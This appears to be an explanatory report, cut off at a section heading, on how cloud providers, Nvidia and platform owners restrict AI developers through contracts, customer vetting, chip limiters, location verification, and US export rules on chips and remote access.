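# Default limits on AI training and computing power set by cloud providers, chip makers and platform owners

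## Who can restrict AI developers, and by what means

An artificial intelligence (AI) developer seldom owns everything it needs to build a model and bring it to the public. It buys or rents specialised chips, often runs them in other companies' data centres, and reaches many of its users through app stores and messaging services. The companies that supply these things can turn a customer away or attach conditions to what they sell, and they usually need no new law to do it. Where an AI developer cannot easily do without a company's chips, rented computers or platform, that company is a gatekeeper. (The EU's Digital Markets Act gives the word a separate legal meaning, for large platforms that the European Commission has designated.)

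### From chip to user

The chain begins with a chip maker such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips and pays other firms to manufacture them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that computing power, or compute, is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold from a particular buyer, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are files that people can copy at almost no cost. Large clusters of chips are also hard to hide, their output is easy to measure, and a handful of companies dominate several steps of chip production. The paper is mainly about how governments could use these properties, but they also help private sellers, who can refuse a sale, ration deliveries, offer a weaker version or withhold software. Sellers lose most of this leverage once they have delivered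 the chip, unless the maker has built a limit into the product.

Chips then go into data centres, which are expensive to build, so developers often rent computing power from cloud companies (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud*). These are either hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, or neoclouds, smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Cloud companies supply computing power hour by hour, so they can refuse a new customer, cap the number of chips an existing customer may use, or switch off machines in the middle of a job. Some hyperscalers also build models themselves or own shares in developers that rent from them, which complicates any decision to refuse a customer.

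Model developers buy from cloud providers and chip makers, but they are also suppliers. Other businesses build products on models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the developer can close their accounts, block certain requests, or decline to release the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces.

Platform owners can restrict AI developers' access to users. Apple can reject an app or delay an update. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, can bar chatbots from the connection that businesses use to message their customers. These measures can keep a developer from reaching users, but they can't stop it from training a model. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages for their owners, can restrict training data by blocking crawlers, the programs that copy pages in bulk. This withholds some of the material from which models learn.

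### Training, inference and how to measure them

Training produces or changes a model by running through a large body of text or other data and adjusting the model's parameters a little at each step. Inference runs the finished model to get answers. Both consist almost entirely of simple arithmetic, and the usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A total in FLOP is an amount of computation, while a chip's speed is the number of operations it performs per second, usually given in trillions ("teraFLOPS").

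For training, the European Commission (2025) offers a short formula in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act: six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the model trains. It suits large language models of a common type that use all their parameters for every token. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

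The other, hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. The Commission rates an Nvidia H100 at 989 teraFLOPS. If the chip achieves half of that, it performs about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day. Training the model above would take one such chip almost five years, but a thousand of them less than two days, which is why suppliers who can provide thousands of chips are important.

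A cloud company can use the hardware method without knowing anything about the model, because it knows how many chips it rented out and for how long. But its total would differ from the developer's, because the Commission lets developers leave out exploratory research and the testing of finished models, and a company that counts only chip-hours cannot separate these from the main training run.

Inference takes much less computation per use than training. By a common rule of thumb, two of the six operations in the training formula compute an output and the other four correct the parameters. Inference needs only the first two. The same model would use 2 × 3.8 billion, or 7.6 billion, FLOP on each token, and about 3.8 trillion on an answer of 500 tokens. Roughly 20 billion such answers would take as much computation as the training run. A popular service can produce that many, so a developer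 still needs rented chips after training ends.

US export officials rate chips by total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines TPP as a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation (the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies). An important threshold in the rules is a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches at 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

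Nvidia advertises its H200 chip at 1,979 teraFLOPS for 16-bit numbers. That speed depends on "sparsity", a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero, and the export rules count the speed without it. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* puts this at 989 teraFLOPS, half the advertised figure. The calculation is then:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

TPP and FLOP totals do not convert directly into each other, because TPP weights operations by bit length and the European Commission's FLOP count does not. An H200 therefore accumulates FLOP twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, although its TPP is the same.

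Governments set the TPP thresholds, and a chip maker that follows them is obeying the law. But the same rules can also require private companies to enforce restrictions on others. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000, including the H200. As one condition, the Chinese recipient must screen its own customers to prevent barred parties from using the chips remotely.

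### Four means of restriction

The most familiar means is a contract term in which the customer promises to avoid uses the supplier forbids. Nothing physically prevents those uses, so the term's effectiveness depends on how likely the supplier is to notice a breach and how willing it is to act on one.

A supplier can also choose its customers. It may turn down applicants from certain countries or sectors, or run a know-your-customer (KYC) check to find out who the customer is, who owns it and, in some schemes, what it plans to do. Heim and colleagues compare this with the duties of banks, which must verify identities and stop illicit payments, and of airlines, which must check passengers and sometimes deny them boarding. A supplier can screen customers without seeing their work, but refusing a company then blocks its harmless projects along with the worrying ones. The company may also regain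 access through a subsidiary or reseller.

Technical limits take effect without anyone having to consult a contract. A chip maker can slow down a particular kind of calculation, a cloud provider can cap the chips available to one account, and a model developer can filter requests. Sastry and colleagues list more ambitious ideas, including physical limits on the connections between chips to cap the size of a cluster, remote enforcement through the hardware, and "multiparty control", which would prevent any one party from starting a risky training run alone. They present these as illustrations, disagree among themselves about which would be desirable, and warn that some of the wider set of compute policies still need fundamental research. Technical limits also depend on what a machine can measure, such as the number of chips or the pattern of a calculation, and these measurements usually don't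 show what the calculation is for.

The remaining means is default settings, which apply unless someone changes them. An opt-out restriction applies until someone switches it off, while an opt-in restriction applies only once someone switches it on. Because many customers never change the setting, the two can have very different effects even if the engineering is identical. The person who controls the setting may also not be the one it affects. For example, a website owner who leaves a block on crawlers in place restricts AI developers.

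A default limit is a restriction that applies to every customer unless the supplier grants an exemption or the customer changes a setting. A security feature that buyers can choose to install does not qualify. A cut-off is a decision to stop serving one named customer. According to a 2021 post by the research firm Gartner, Google's cloud barred customers on its standard online contract from mining cryptocurrency, which is legal, unless they had switched to paying by invoice. This was a default limit, whereas closing one mining company's account over an unpaid bill would have been a cut-off.

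A supplier may cut off a customer for breaking a rule that applies to all its customers. In that case, the rule and the decision to enforce it deserve separate scrutiny, because a company can have a strict rule for years and enforce it only once.

### What a cloud customer agrees to

The rules on forbidden uses are usually in an acceptable use policy, a document separate from the main contract. For example, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), incorporates its policies by reference into its standard agreement, which AWS (2026) updated in June. A customer accepts the agreement by clicking "I Accept" or starting to use a service, and is then bound by the acceptable use policy even without having opened it. The customer is also responsible for its own users, so a developer whose chatbot runs on AWS is responsible if the chatbot's users break the rules.

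AWS's one-page policy (2021) prohibits illegal or fraudulent activity, violating other people's rights, promoting violence or other serious harm, child sexual exploitation, attacks on computer systems, and spam. It has no category for training AI models of any size. To act against a training run under this policy, AWS would have to justify treating it as a violation of one of these six prohibitions, perhaps the one on "serious harm".

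AWS's main customer agreement gives it broad powers to restrict customers. AWS may suspend a customer immediately, on notice, if it reasonably determines that the customer is in material breach, or that the customer's use poses a security risk, could expose anyone to liability or could be fraudulent. For prohibited content, its service terms say that AWS first notifies the customer and may intervene if the material is still there after two business days. AWS may also end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. It promises customers more warning, at least 12 months, before it withdraws an important function they are using, except in emergencies or where legal obligations prevent it.

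The terms can change after a customer accepts them. TechTarget's *Business vs. provider*, a guide to restrictions in AI software, distinguishes contracts, which both sides must agree to change, from policies, which the provider can change alone. This distinction matters little for AWS's standard customers, because AWS can revise both the agreement and its policies by posting a new version on its website, and customers accept the revision by continuing to use the service.

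Large customers rarely accept such terms unchanged. Gartner distinguishes "click-through" agreements, which customers can only accept or decline, from enterprise agreements, which the two sides' lawyers negotiate. Providers decide who qualifies for an enterprise agreement, for instance by setting a minimum spend, and customers with bigger deals can obtain more concessions, such as more time to remedy a breach of contract and more notice of changes. The acceptable use policy is not negotiable, but a customer in a grey area can have the provider's interpretation of it written into the contract. For example, a security firm that breaks into its clients' systems at their request might ask for this.

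According to Gartner, providers also enforce their terms differently for click-through and enterprise customers. They know little about click-through customers and may suspend them quickly, sometimes automatically. They tend to assume that an enterprise customer broke the rules by accident, and they offer help. Because they want the revenue, they try to avoid terminating any customer. This account rests on one analyst's experience and conversations, and it predates the boom in large AI models, but its reasoning still applies. The developers able to pay for the largest training runs are the ones most likely to have negotiated their terms. A limit that exists only in the standard contract will therefore mostly restrict small customers, and published terms are a weak guide to what a leading AI company has actually signed.

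Private companies are generally free to choose their customers, and they do not normally have to give a good reason for refusing to sell. Competition law can override that freedom, chiefly when a dominant company's refusal to deal harms competition. Discrimination law forbids refusals on grounds such as race or religion. A contract already in force may require the supplier to deliver the capacity it promised, or to wait out a notice period before ending service.

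### Four questions about any restriction

One way to compare restrictions as different as a chip's firmware and an app store's rules is to ask what the supplier could see. Heim and colleagues conclude that billing records and basic data on hardware use probably allow a cloud company to recognise large-scale training and add up the compute used. Without access to the customer's code and data, the company could not find out which data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. AWS promises not to access or use customers' content except as needed to provide the service or comply with the law. A chip maker may see nothing after the sale, and an app store sees the app but not the training run behind it.

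A supplier could warn a customer, slow or suspend supply, or end it altogether. How much any of these measures hurts the customer depends on whether it can switch to another supplier and how soon.

Developers can plan for a default limit because it is a general rule they can read in advance. A decision to cut off one customer depends on facts about that customer, which outsiders may never learn.

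A customer can sometimes override a supplier's decision by changing a setting, and the supplier's management can sometimes do so by granting an exemption. A court may enforce a contract, though AWS's standard agreement excludes liability for lost profits and generally caps damages at what the customer paid for the relevant service in the preceding 12 months. Governments can forbid a sale that the supplier wanted to make. They can also get a customer dropped without a formal order, since AWS reserves the right to terminate immediately in response to "requests of governmental entities".

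## Nvidia's mining limiter and its optional location check

In 2021 Nvidia began selling graphics cards that slowed down by default when used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and buyers had no setting to turn this limit off. In December 2025 it announced software that can estimate where its data-centre chips are. Customers could choose whether to install the software, which reported on the chips but did not limit them. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software.

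### The Lite Hash Rate limiter

Graphics processing units (GPUs) were developed to draw video-game images, but they are good at any job that splits into many small calculations. Training AI models is one such job, and mining Ethereum was another. Miners competed to find a number that gave a result below a target when put through a fixed public formula. They could find it only by guessing, so their income depended on how many guesses, or hashes, a graphics card made per second (its "hash rate"). By early 2021 Ethereum was so valuable that miners were buying gaming cards in bulk, and gamers struggled to find any at list price.

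Nvidia announced the limiter that February for a single card, the GeForce RTX 3060, a week before the card went on sale. It said the driver, the software that runs the card, would detect particular features of Ethereum's algorithm and cut the hash rate by about half. In May it extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. The RTX 3080 Ti and 3070 Ti had the limit from their launch in June. Nvidia did not limit the RTX 3090, then the most expensive card of that generation, or cards that people already owned.

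Nvidia did not publish the features it looked for, but Ethereum mining left an unusually regular trace. Each guess involved 64 reads of 128 bytes, at unpredictable places in a table of more than four gigabytes. That makes 8,192 bytes per guess. An RTX 3060 can read about 360 billion bytes a second from its memory, so it could make at most:

360 billion ÷ 8,192 ≈ 44 million guesses a second

A mining card therefore spent hours fetching small, scattered pieces of data as fast as its memory allowed, which games do not do. Every miner also used the same formula, because the Ethereum network accepted only answers produced by that exact formula. Nvidia could run the check on the card itself and did not need to collect information about its customers.

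Halving a card's mining speed more than halved its profit. For example, a $600 card that earns $5 a day from mining and uses $1 of electricity a day would pay for itself in 150 days. If its hash rate halved and its electricity bill stayed the same, its daily profit would fall from $4 to $1.50 and it would need 400 days.

Nvidia presented the limiter as a way to get cards to gamers, and it had commercial reasons to want that. Miners buy heavily when cryptocurrency prices are high, then stop buying and resell their used cards, which compete with new ones. After prices collapsed in 2018, unsold cards piled up, and Nvidia's gaming revenue in the quarter ending January 2019 was 45% lower than a year earlier. Nvidia introduced a separate product for miners alongside the limiter, the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor. It had no video output, so gamers would have little use for second-hand units. The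 processor brought in $550 million in the fiscal year ending January 2022, about 2% of Nvidia's revenue.

Miners defeated the limiter in stages, recovering much of the lost speed during 2021 and nearly all of it by May 2022, about fifteen months after the first limited card went on sale. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and Nvidia removed the limit in a driver update the following month. It is hard to tell how many cards the limiter diverted to gamers. Card prices stayed well above list price through 2021 and fell in 2022, when mining was becoming less profitable anyway.

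### The licence clause against data-centre use

Nvidia had earlier tried to separate its customers by contract. In late December 2017, it added a clause to the GeForce driver licence that barred data centre use for everything except blockchain processing. The licence therefore allowed cryptocurrency miners, but not AI companies, to run gaming cards in data centres.

This affected AI researchers because many university groups and small companies trained models on servers full of gaming cards to avoid buying Nvidia's data-centre products, which cost several times more. The Titan V, a $2,999 card under the same licence, used the same chip as the V100 data-centre card, which sold for roughly three times as much. The licence did not define a data centre, so a university could not be sure whether a rack of machines in its basement counted as one.

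Nvidia defended the clause by saying it had not designed these cards for continuous use in densely packed racks. This is a reasonable engineering concern, but it applies equally to mining, which the clause allowed. After researchers complained, the company said it did not intend to prohibit non-commercial research or other research below data-centre scale. That helped universities, but a start-up renting out GeForce servers would still have breached the licence.

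Nvidia could not see where customers had installed its cards, so the clause mainly restricted organisations whose lawyers reviewed licences and hosting companies that advertised their hardware.

### Why AI training is harder to recognise

A technical limit on AI training would need a recognisable pattern to detect, as mining had. But training covers many methods, and developers constantly change the design of their models, the precision of the numbers and the order of the calculations. The results don't have to match an exact formula, so a calculation can differ slightly and still produce a useful model. Training consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, which GPUs also do for inference, scientific simulations and, on gaming cards, sharpening the picture.

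Chips that train a model together must regularly exchange corrections to its parameters, and a cloud company that can monitor the whole cluster may be able to spot this pattern. A single chip handles only its share of the job, and its activity would look much the same if a student were adjusting a small model on one machine. The largest training runs differ from smaller ones in their total computation across thousands of chips over weeks or months, which can't be measured from any single chip.

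A chip maker would also have to decide what to do after recognising training. Halving the speed ruined many miners' business, but a well-funded developer could wait longer or buy more chips. The 3.3-trillion-token training run that takes a thousand H100s less than two days at normal speed would take about three and a half days at half speed. False alarms would do more harm than they did with mining, because a customer might lose days of paid-for scientific work. Nvidia wanted miners to buy a different product, but many of its data-centre customers buy chips to train models. A limit aimed only at the largest or least trusted developers would need information from outside the chip, such as who the customer is and how many other chips are working on the same job.

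### What the location software reports

A location check avoids most of these difficulties because a chip's location does not depend on what it is calculating. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built such a check and had been demonstrating it privately. An Nvidia official said the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay when the chip communicates with Nvidia's servers, about as precisely as other internet services can.

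Nvidia gave location only a minor place in its own announcement that month. It described an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for keeping large numbers of GPUs running well. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on the computers that contain the GPUs. The agent sends data on power use, temperature, workload, memory, connections and errors to an online dashboard that Nvidia hosts. Operators can view all their machines at once or by "compute zone", a group of machines enrolled at the same site. The agent can read this data but cannot change how a GPU works, and Nvidia promised to publish the agent's source code so that customers could check it.

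Nvidia made the service, Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026, free of charge. With the release, it gave more detail on attestation, which lets a chip prove its identity and condition. Nvidia says the agent first collects measurements of the GPU's internal software and configuration. The GPU signs them with a digital certificate stored on the chip, and a remote Nvidia service compares them with reference values from when Nvidia built that software. The customer gets a pass or a fail, daily or on request. Signatures like these matter for a location check because without them a different machine could answer in the chip's place.

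Fleet Intelligence can attest only Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Owners of older Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, can only monitor them. This leaves out hardware that smugglers already trade. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a New York Times report of vendors openly selling controlled H100s at a market in Shenzhen. The limitation may be temporary, since researchers have demonstrated location checks on H100s.

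### What a signal's delay can prove

The usual proposal relies on "landmarks", trusted servers whose positions are known. A landmark sends a message to the chip, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, or roughly 200 km per millisecond. Since the signal has to go there and back, the greatest possible distance is:

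distance (km) ≈ 200 × round-trip time (ms) ÷ 2

A round trip of 2 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within 200 km of the landmark. A very cautious inspector would allow for 300 km, because radio signals travel through air faster than light travels through glass.

A long delay proves much less than a short one. A signal can't arrive sooner than physics permits, but indirect cable routes, congested networks and busy computers can all delay it, and an owner could deliberately hold back a reply. A 40-millisecond round trip is possible whether the chip is 4,000 km away or in the next room. The test can show that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it is far away. It can confirm that a chip is where its owner says it is. If it doesn't, an inspector has a reason to investigate but no proof that the chip is in China.

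The location check's usefulness depends on geography. A chip that replies to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 km of it, which rules out Hainan, China's southernmost province, almost 2,000 km away. Hanoi is only about 150 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would have to get a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China. Real networks add delays, so the landmark would need to be close to the data centre. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, earlier research found that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also rates delay-based schemes as the most promising approach.

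The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports location checks, gives a median error of about 60 miles (97 km). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a less favourable assessment by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which puts accuracy at about 20 miles at best, too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart reliably. Both figures are for estimated positions, which software usually calculates by combining delays from several servers. These estimates can be wrong, but the maximum distance holds however slow the network is, provided that the right chip answered and the landmark's clock can be trusted.

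Even a perfectly accurate location check would not show who is using the chip. A critic in Tech Policy Press points out that a GPU in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks can help find smuggled hardware, but they do not help detect a Chinese company renting a chip in a permitted location.

### The dispute over kill switches

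An argument four months earlier helps explain why Nvidia made the software optional. In the summer of 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration questioned the company about the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export rules. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* reports that the regulator was concerned H20s might contain features for tracking them or shutting them down remotely. The timing was awkward because the US government had just said it would allow H20 sales to China again. Meanwhile, members of Congress were asking for location checks on exported chips.

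Days later Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denied that its chips had such features and argued against ever adding them. A kill switch is a control that lets someone disable a chip remotely, and a backdoor is a hidden way into a system. Nvidia's main argument was that these features would be a security risk. Its GPUs run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, and anyone who stole or discovered the means of disabling the chips could disable all of these. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device that gave the US government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the design, and the government dropped it. Nvidia also warned that built-in controls would destroy trust in American technology.

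In the same post, Nvidia accepted optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's "find my phone" feature, saying such tools were "not hardware backdoors". Fleet Intelligence fits that description because the customer installs it and its agent cannot alter the chip. If Nvidia had made it compulsory in December 2025, the company would have found it harder to reassure Chinese regulators. Cloud companies might also have objected, since records of power use can reveal when they are training models.

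The security argument is strong against remote shutdown, which would give attackers an obvious target, but much weaker against location reporting. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* makes this reply on behalf of the bill's supporters. A delay check needs only a software update, cannot stop a chip, and reveals nothing about the models or data on it. The fund also quotes Nvidia's statement about user-controlled software to support its case.

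Neither side mentions that smugglers also control the software on their chips. A customer that has diverted its chips will not volunteer to install a location check. Making Fleet Intelligence optional makes it acceptable to honest customers, but also easy for dishonest ones to avoid. The dispute is therefore about whether reporting should be compulsory and what should happen to a chip that does not report.

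Nvidia had also already sold chips with a restriction, the mining limiter, that their owners could not turn off. The limiter differed from a kill switch in important ways, since Nvidia announced it publicly, labelled most of the cards and did not need to send them commands. But it shows that Nvidia was willing to limit what customers did with hardware they owned when this suited its business. Its 2025 objection is best read as an objection to remote control by outsiders, rather than a general principle that buyers must control everything a chip does.

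### The Chip Security Act

Much of this dispute stems from the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025. One of its sponsors, Bill Foster, is a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips. He originally wanted to verify that exported chips were where their licences allowed and to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), the policy researcher Tim Fist said that US export officials had no idea which chips to investigate once they had gone abroad. He said even country-level location checks would let officials set aside the chips that were very likely in the right place and concentrate on the rest.

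The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a softer version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, the bill did not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and it let the Commerce Department waive some requirements if they would harm American competitiveness. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the central provision, under which Commerce must, within a year of the bill becoming law, require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably reveal illegal diversion, as far as practicable. Delay checks and periodic inspections are two options. Rehman, who stresses that she is not a legal expert, objects that the text does not require surprise inspections, so a smuggler could prepare for an auditor's visit.

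The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the passage it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the bill as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing (a block on operation outside a permitted area). This stops officials from using the bill to demand such a mechanism, but does not by itself stop a chip maker from adding one voluntarily or a later Congress from requiring one. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Foster has said he will propose a stricter law next year, which would require advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting. Critics who feared that location checks would lead to more intrusive controls therefore have some grounds for concern.

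The industry also objected that the technology might not work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Foster later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the technology was feasible. Foster has an interest in the bill, and his account is hard to check because the representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it. But Nvidia had publicly acknowledged that it could develop a way for chips to transmit limited information, including their location. That acknowledgment and the release of Fleet Intelligence make it difficult to argue that country-level checks are impossible, though it is less certain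 that they would withstand determined smugglers on a global scale.

By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to put it in the final version, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to vote on the defence bill.

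### From option to requirement

Three days before that approval, with its chief executive about to testify to the Senate on how its chips had reached China, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which had been opt-in. The software would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. Nvidia also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the hardware was still there. US neoclouds and hyperscalers are exempt from the new requirement.

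Nvidia said Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia is the only source for that figure, and it did not say how many chips it has sold in total. The figure is small compared with the "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs that Nvidia said in May it runs in its own cloud service. It is also smaller than the 140,000 chips that smugglers took into China in 2024, according to an estimate the Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites. The figure does not show how many chips have a verified location, because the service also accepts Hopper chips that it cannot attest.

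The announcement gave no start date and no list of the chips covered. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties either. Fleet Intelligence cannot slow down or disable a chip that stops reporting, so Nvidia's leverage over a customer that ignores the requirement is mainly its control of future deliveries, software and support. That could be enough for companies that need more chips, but a front company that plans to disappear after one shipment has no such reason to cooperate. For *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) spoke to Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a US server supplier with a hub in Malaysia. He worried that new US export rules would slow sales to honest customers there, but said his company would adopt the software if promising to do so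 helped those customers get approval for GPUs.

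## Nvidia's limit on renting chips to Chinese companies

The US has restricted sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China since 2022, and Chinese AI developers responded partly by renting the same chips in other countries. Location checks cannot detect this. In 2026 Nvidia reportedly began to limit the share of their business that its customers could do with Chinese companies. In November the US government added a different kind of limit.

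### Renting as a way around export controls

Export controls traditionally apply when goods, software or technical information cross a border. A Chinese company that rents computers in Malaysia receives none of these. It sends its code and data over the internet, the chips do the calculations, and the results come back. *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes this as a route that Chinese companies could use until the new rule.

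According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of advanced US AI chips. Operators built data centres there to serve Chinese tenants, and smugglers probably took some of the chips on to China. Nvidia benefited from the rentals because it could sell a Malaysian neocloud chips that it could not sell to the neocloud's Chinese tenants.

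### Fewer approved buyers and a 51% rule

By mid-July 2026 Nvidia had reportedly removed more than half of the Asian companies on its list of approved buyers. Three unnamed people said Nvidia had created an internal "white list" to stop chips reaching China through other countries, according to Wang's *Nvidia cuts list of approved Asian chip buyers by more than half* (2026). Constantin's *Nvidia builds a white list* (2026) reports that vetting became stricter in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Nvidia also sent field inspectors and called customers to check that their businesses were genuine, according to Morales's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (2026).

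A white list is a strict default limit because companies not on it cannot buy until Nvidia makes an exception. Nvidia's list is internal, so a company removed from it has no published standard to cite when contesting the decision.

Nvidia set the limit on renting the same summer, but it became public only when the Financial Times reported it on 3 November. Nvidia had told its data-centre customers that they must sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. According to Stan's *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (2026), the newspaper's sources were five people familiar with the matter, who said the rule covered only new contracts and that Nvidia's sales force and regional teams had passed it on verbally. The rule applied to data centres anywhere in the world, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business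 from Chinese customers*.

Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the Financial Times report. Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports* (2026), and most other coverage only repeats it. The best support comes from CNBC, which reported later in November that Nvidia had said it would not sell to customers renting more than 50% of their GPUs to Chinese companies. A limit of roughly half therefore seems likely, but its exact terms are uncertain.

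Even the unit is unclear. The Financial Times wrote of services and CNBC of GPUs, while TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* refers to revenue. These can give different answers. If Chinese tenants use 40% of a neocloud's chips but pay twice as much per chip as everyone else, they provide about 57% of its revenue:

(0.4 × 2) ÷ (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 0.57

This neocloud would pass a test based on chips but fail one based on revenue. A written rule would normally specify which test applies and define a Chinese customer. Without that definition, it is unclear whether a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group counts.

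Nvidia could not measure the share itself because it does not see a neocloud's customer list. According to TechRadar, cloud companies that wanted to keep doing business with Nvidia had to show enough demand from international customers. Nvidia still has to trust their figures or send someone to check them. Its main means of enforcement, as with the location software, was to refuse future sales.

### Why Nvidia would restrict its own customers

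Nvidia apparently wanted to forestall criticism in Washington. Morales attributes the checks on buyers to pressure from Washington, and TechRadar says the 51% rule came amid growing US scrutiny of how Chinese companies were getting advanced chips. Most companies understood the law to permit these rentals, so Nvidia had more reason to worry about a new law than about the courts. By setting its own limit, it could tell Congress that it was already dealing with the problem.

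The limit's design fits that explanation. A neocloud could keep its existing Chinese contracts and still sell up to 49% of its services to Chinese companies, so Nvidia gave up much less business than it would have under a ban. An unwritten rule was also easier to change and to leave unacknowledged in China. When journalists asked about the report, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said she was not aware of it but that Beijing wanted a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory" environment for companies from every country.

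In public, however, Nvidia said that US policy encourages every cloud to "win business everywhere they can", according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*. Nvidia also warned customers about the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the government control remote access to chips through cloud services. Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* reports that Nvidia argued the bill could expose cloud companies and their customers to legal action. By late November, the House of Representatives had passed the bill but the Senate had not.

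### The rule of November 2026

The government acted without waiting for the bill. On 15 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments on it. The announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual description for the Commerce Department to give of its own regulation. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale interprets the phrase as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

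The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The figure is the combined TPP of all the chips to which those companies have access. For the H100, National Law Review calculates:

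12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

Only 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips would exceed the threshold. That is low by the standards of AI training.

TPP measures speed, so the rule limits how fast Chinese companies can compute at a site but not how much they compute in total. A developer that was a site's only Chinese tenant could rent 700 H100s there without crossing the threshold. Running them at half speed for a year would provide about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 145 times the computation in the European Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter example.

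Operators cannot avoid the threshold just by dividing the chips among several buildings, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to share resources and workloads as one unit. A developer could still rent smaller clusters from unconnected operators, but it would struggle to train one large model on them because the chips must constantly exchange corrections to the model.

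#### Checking the customer's customers

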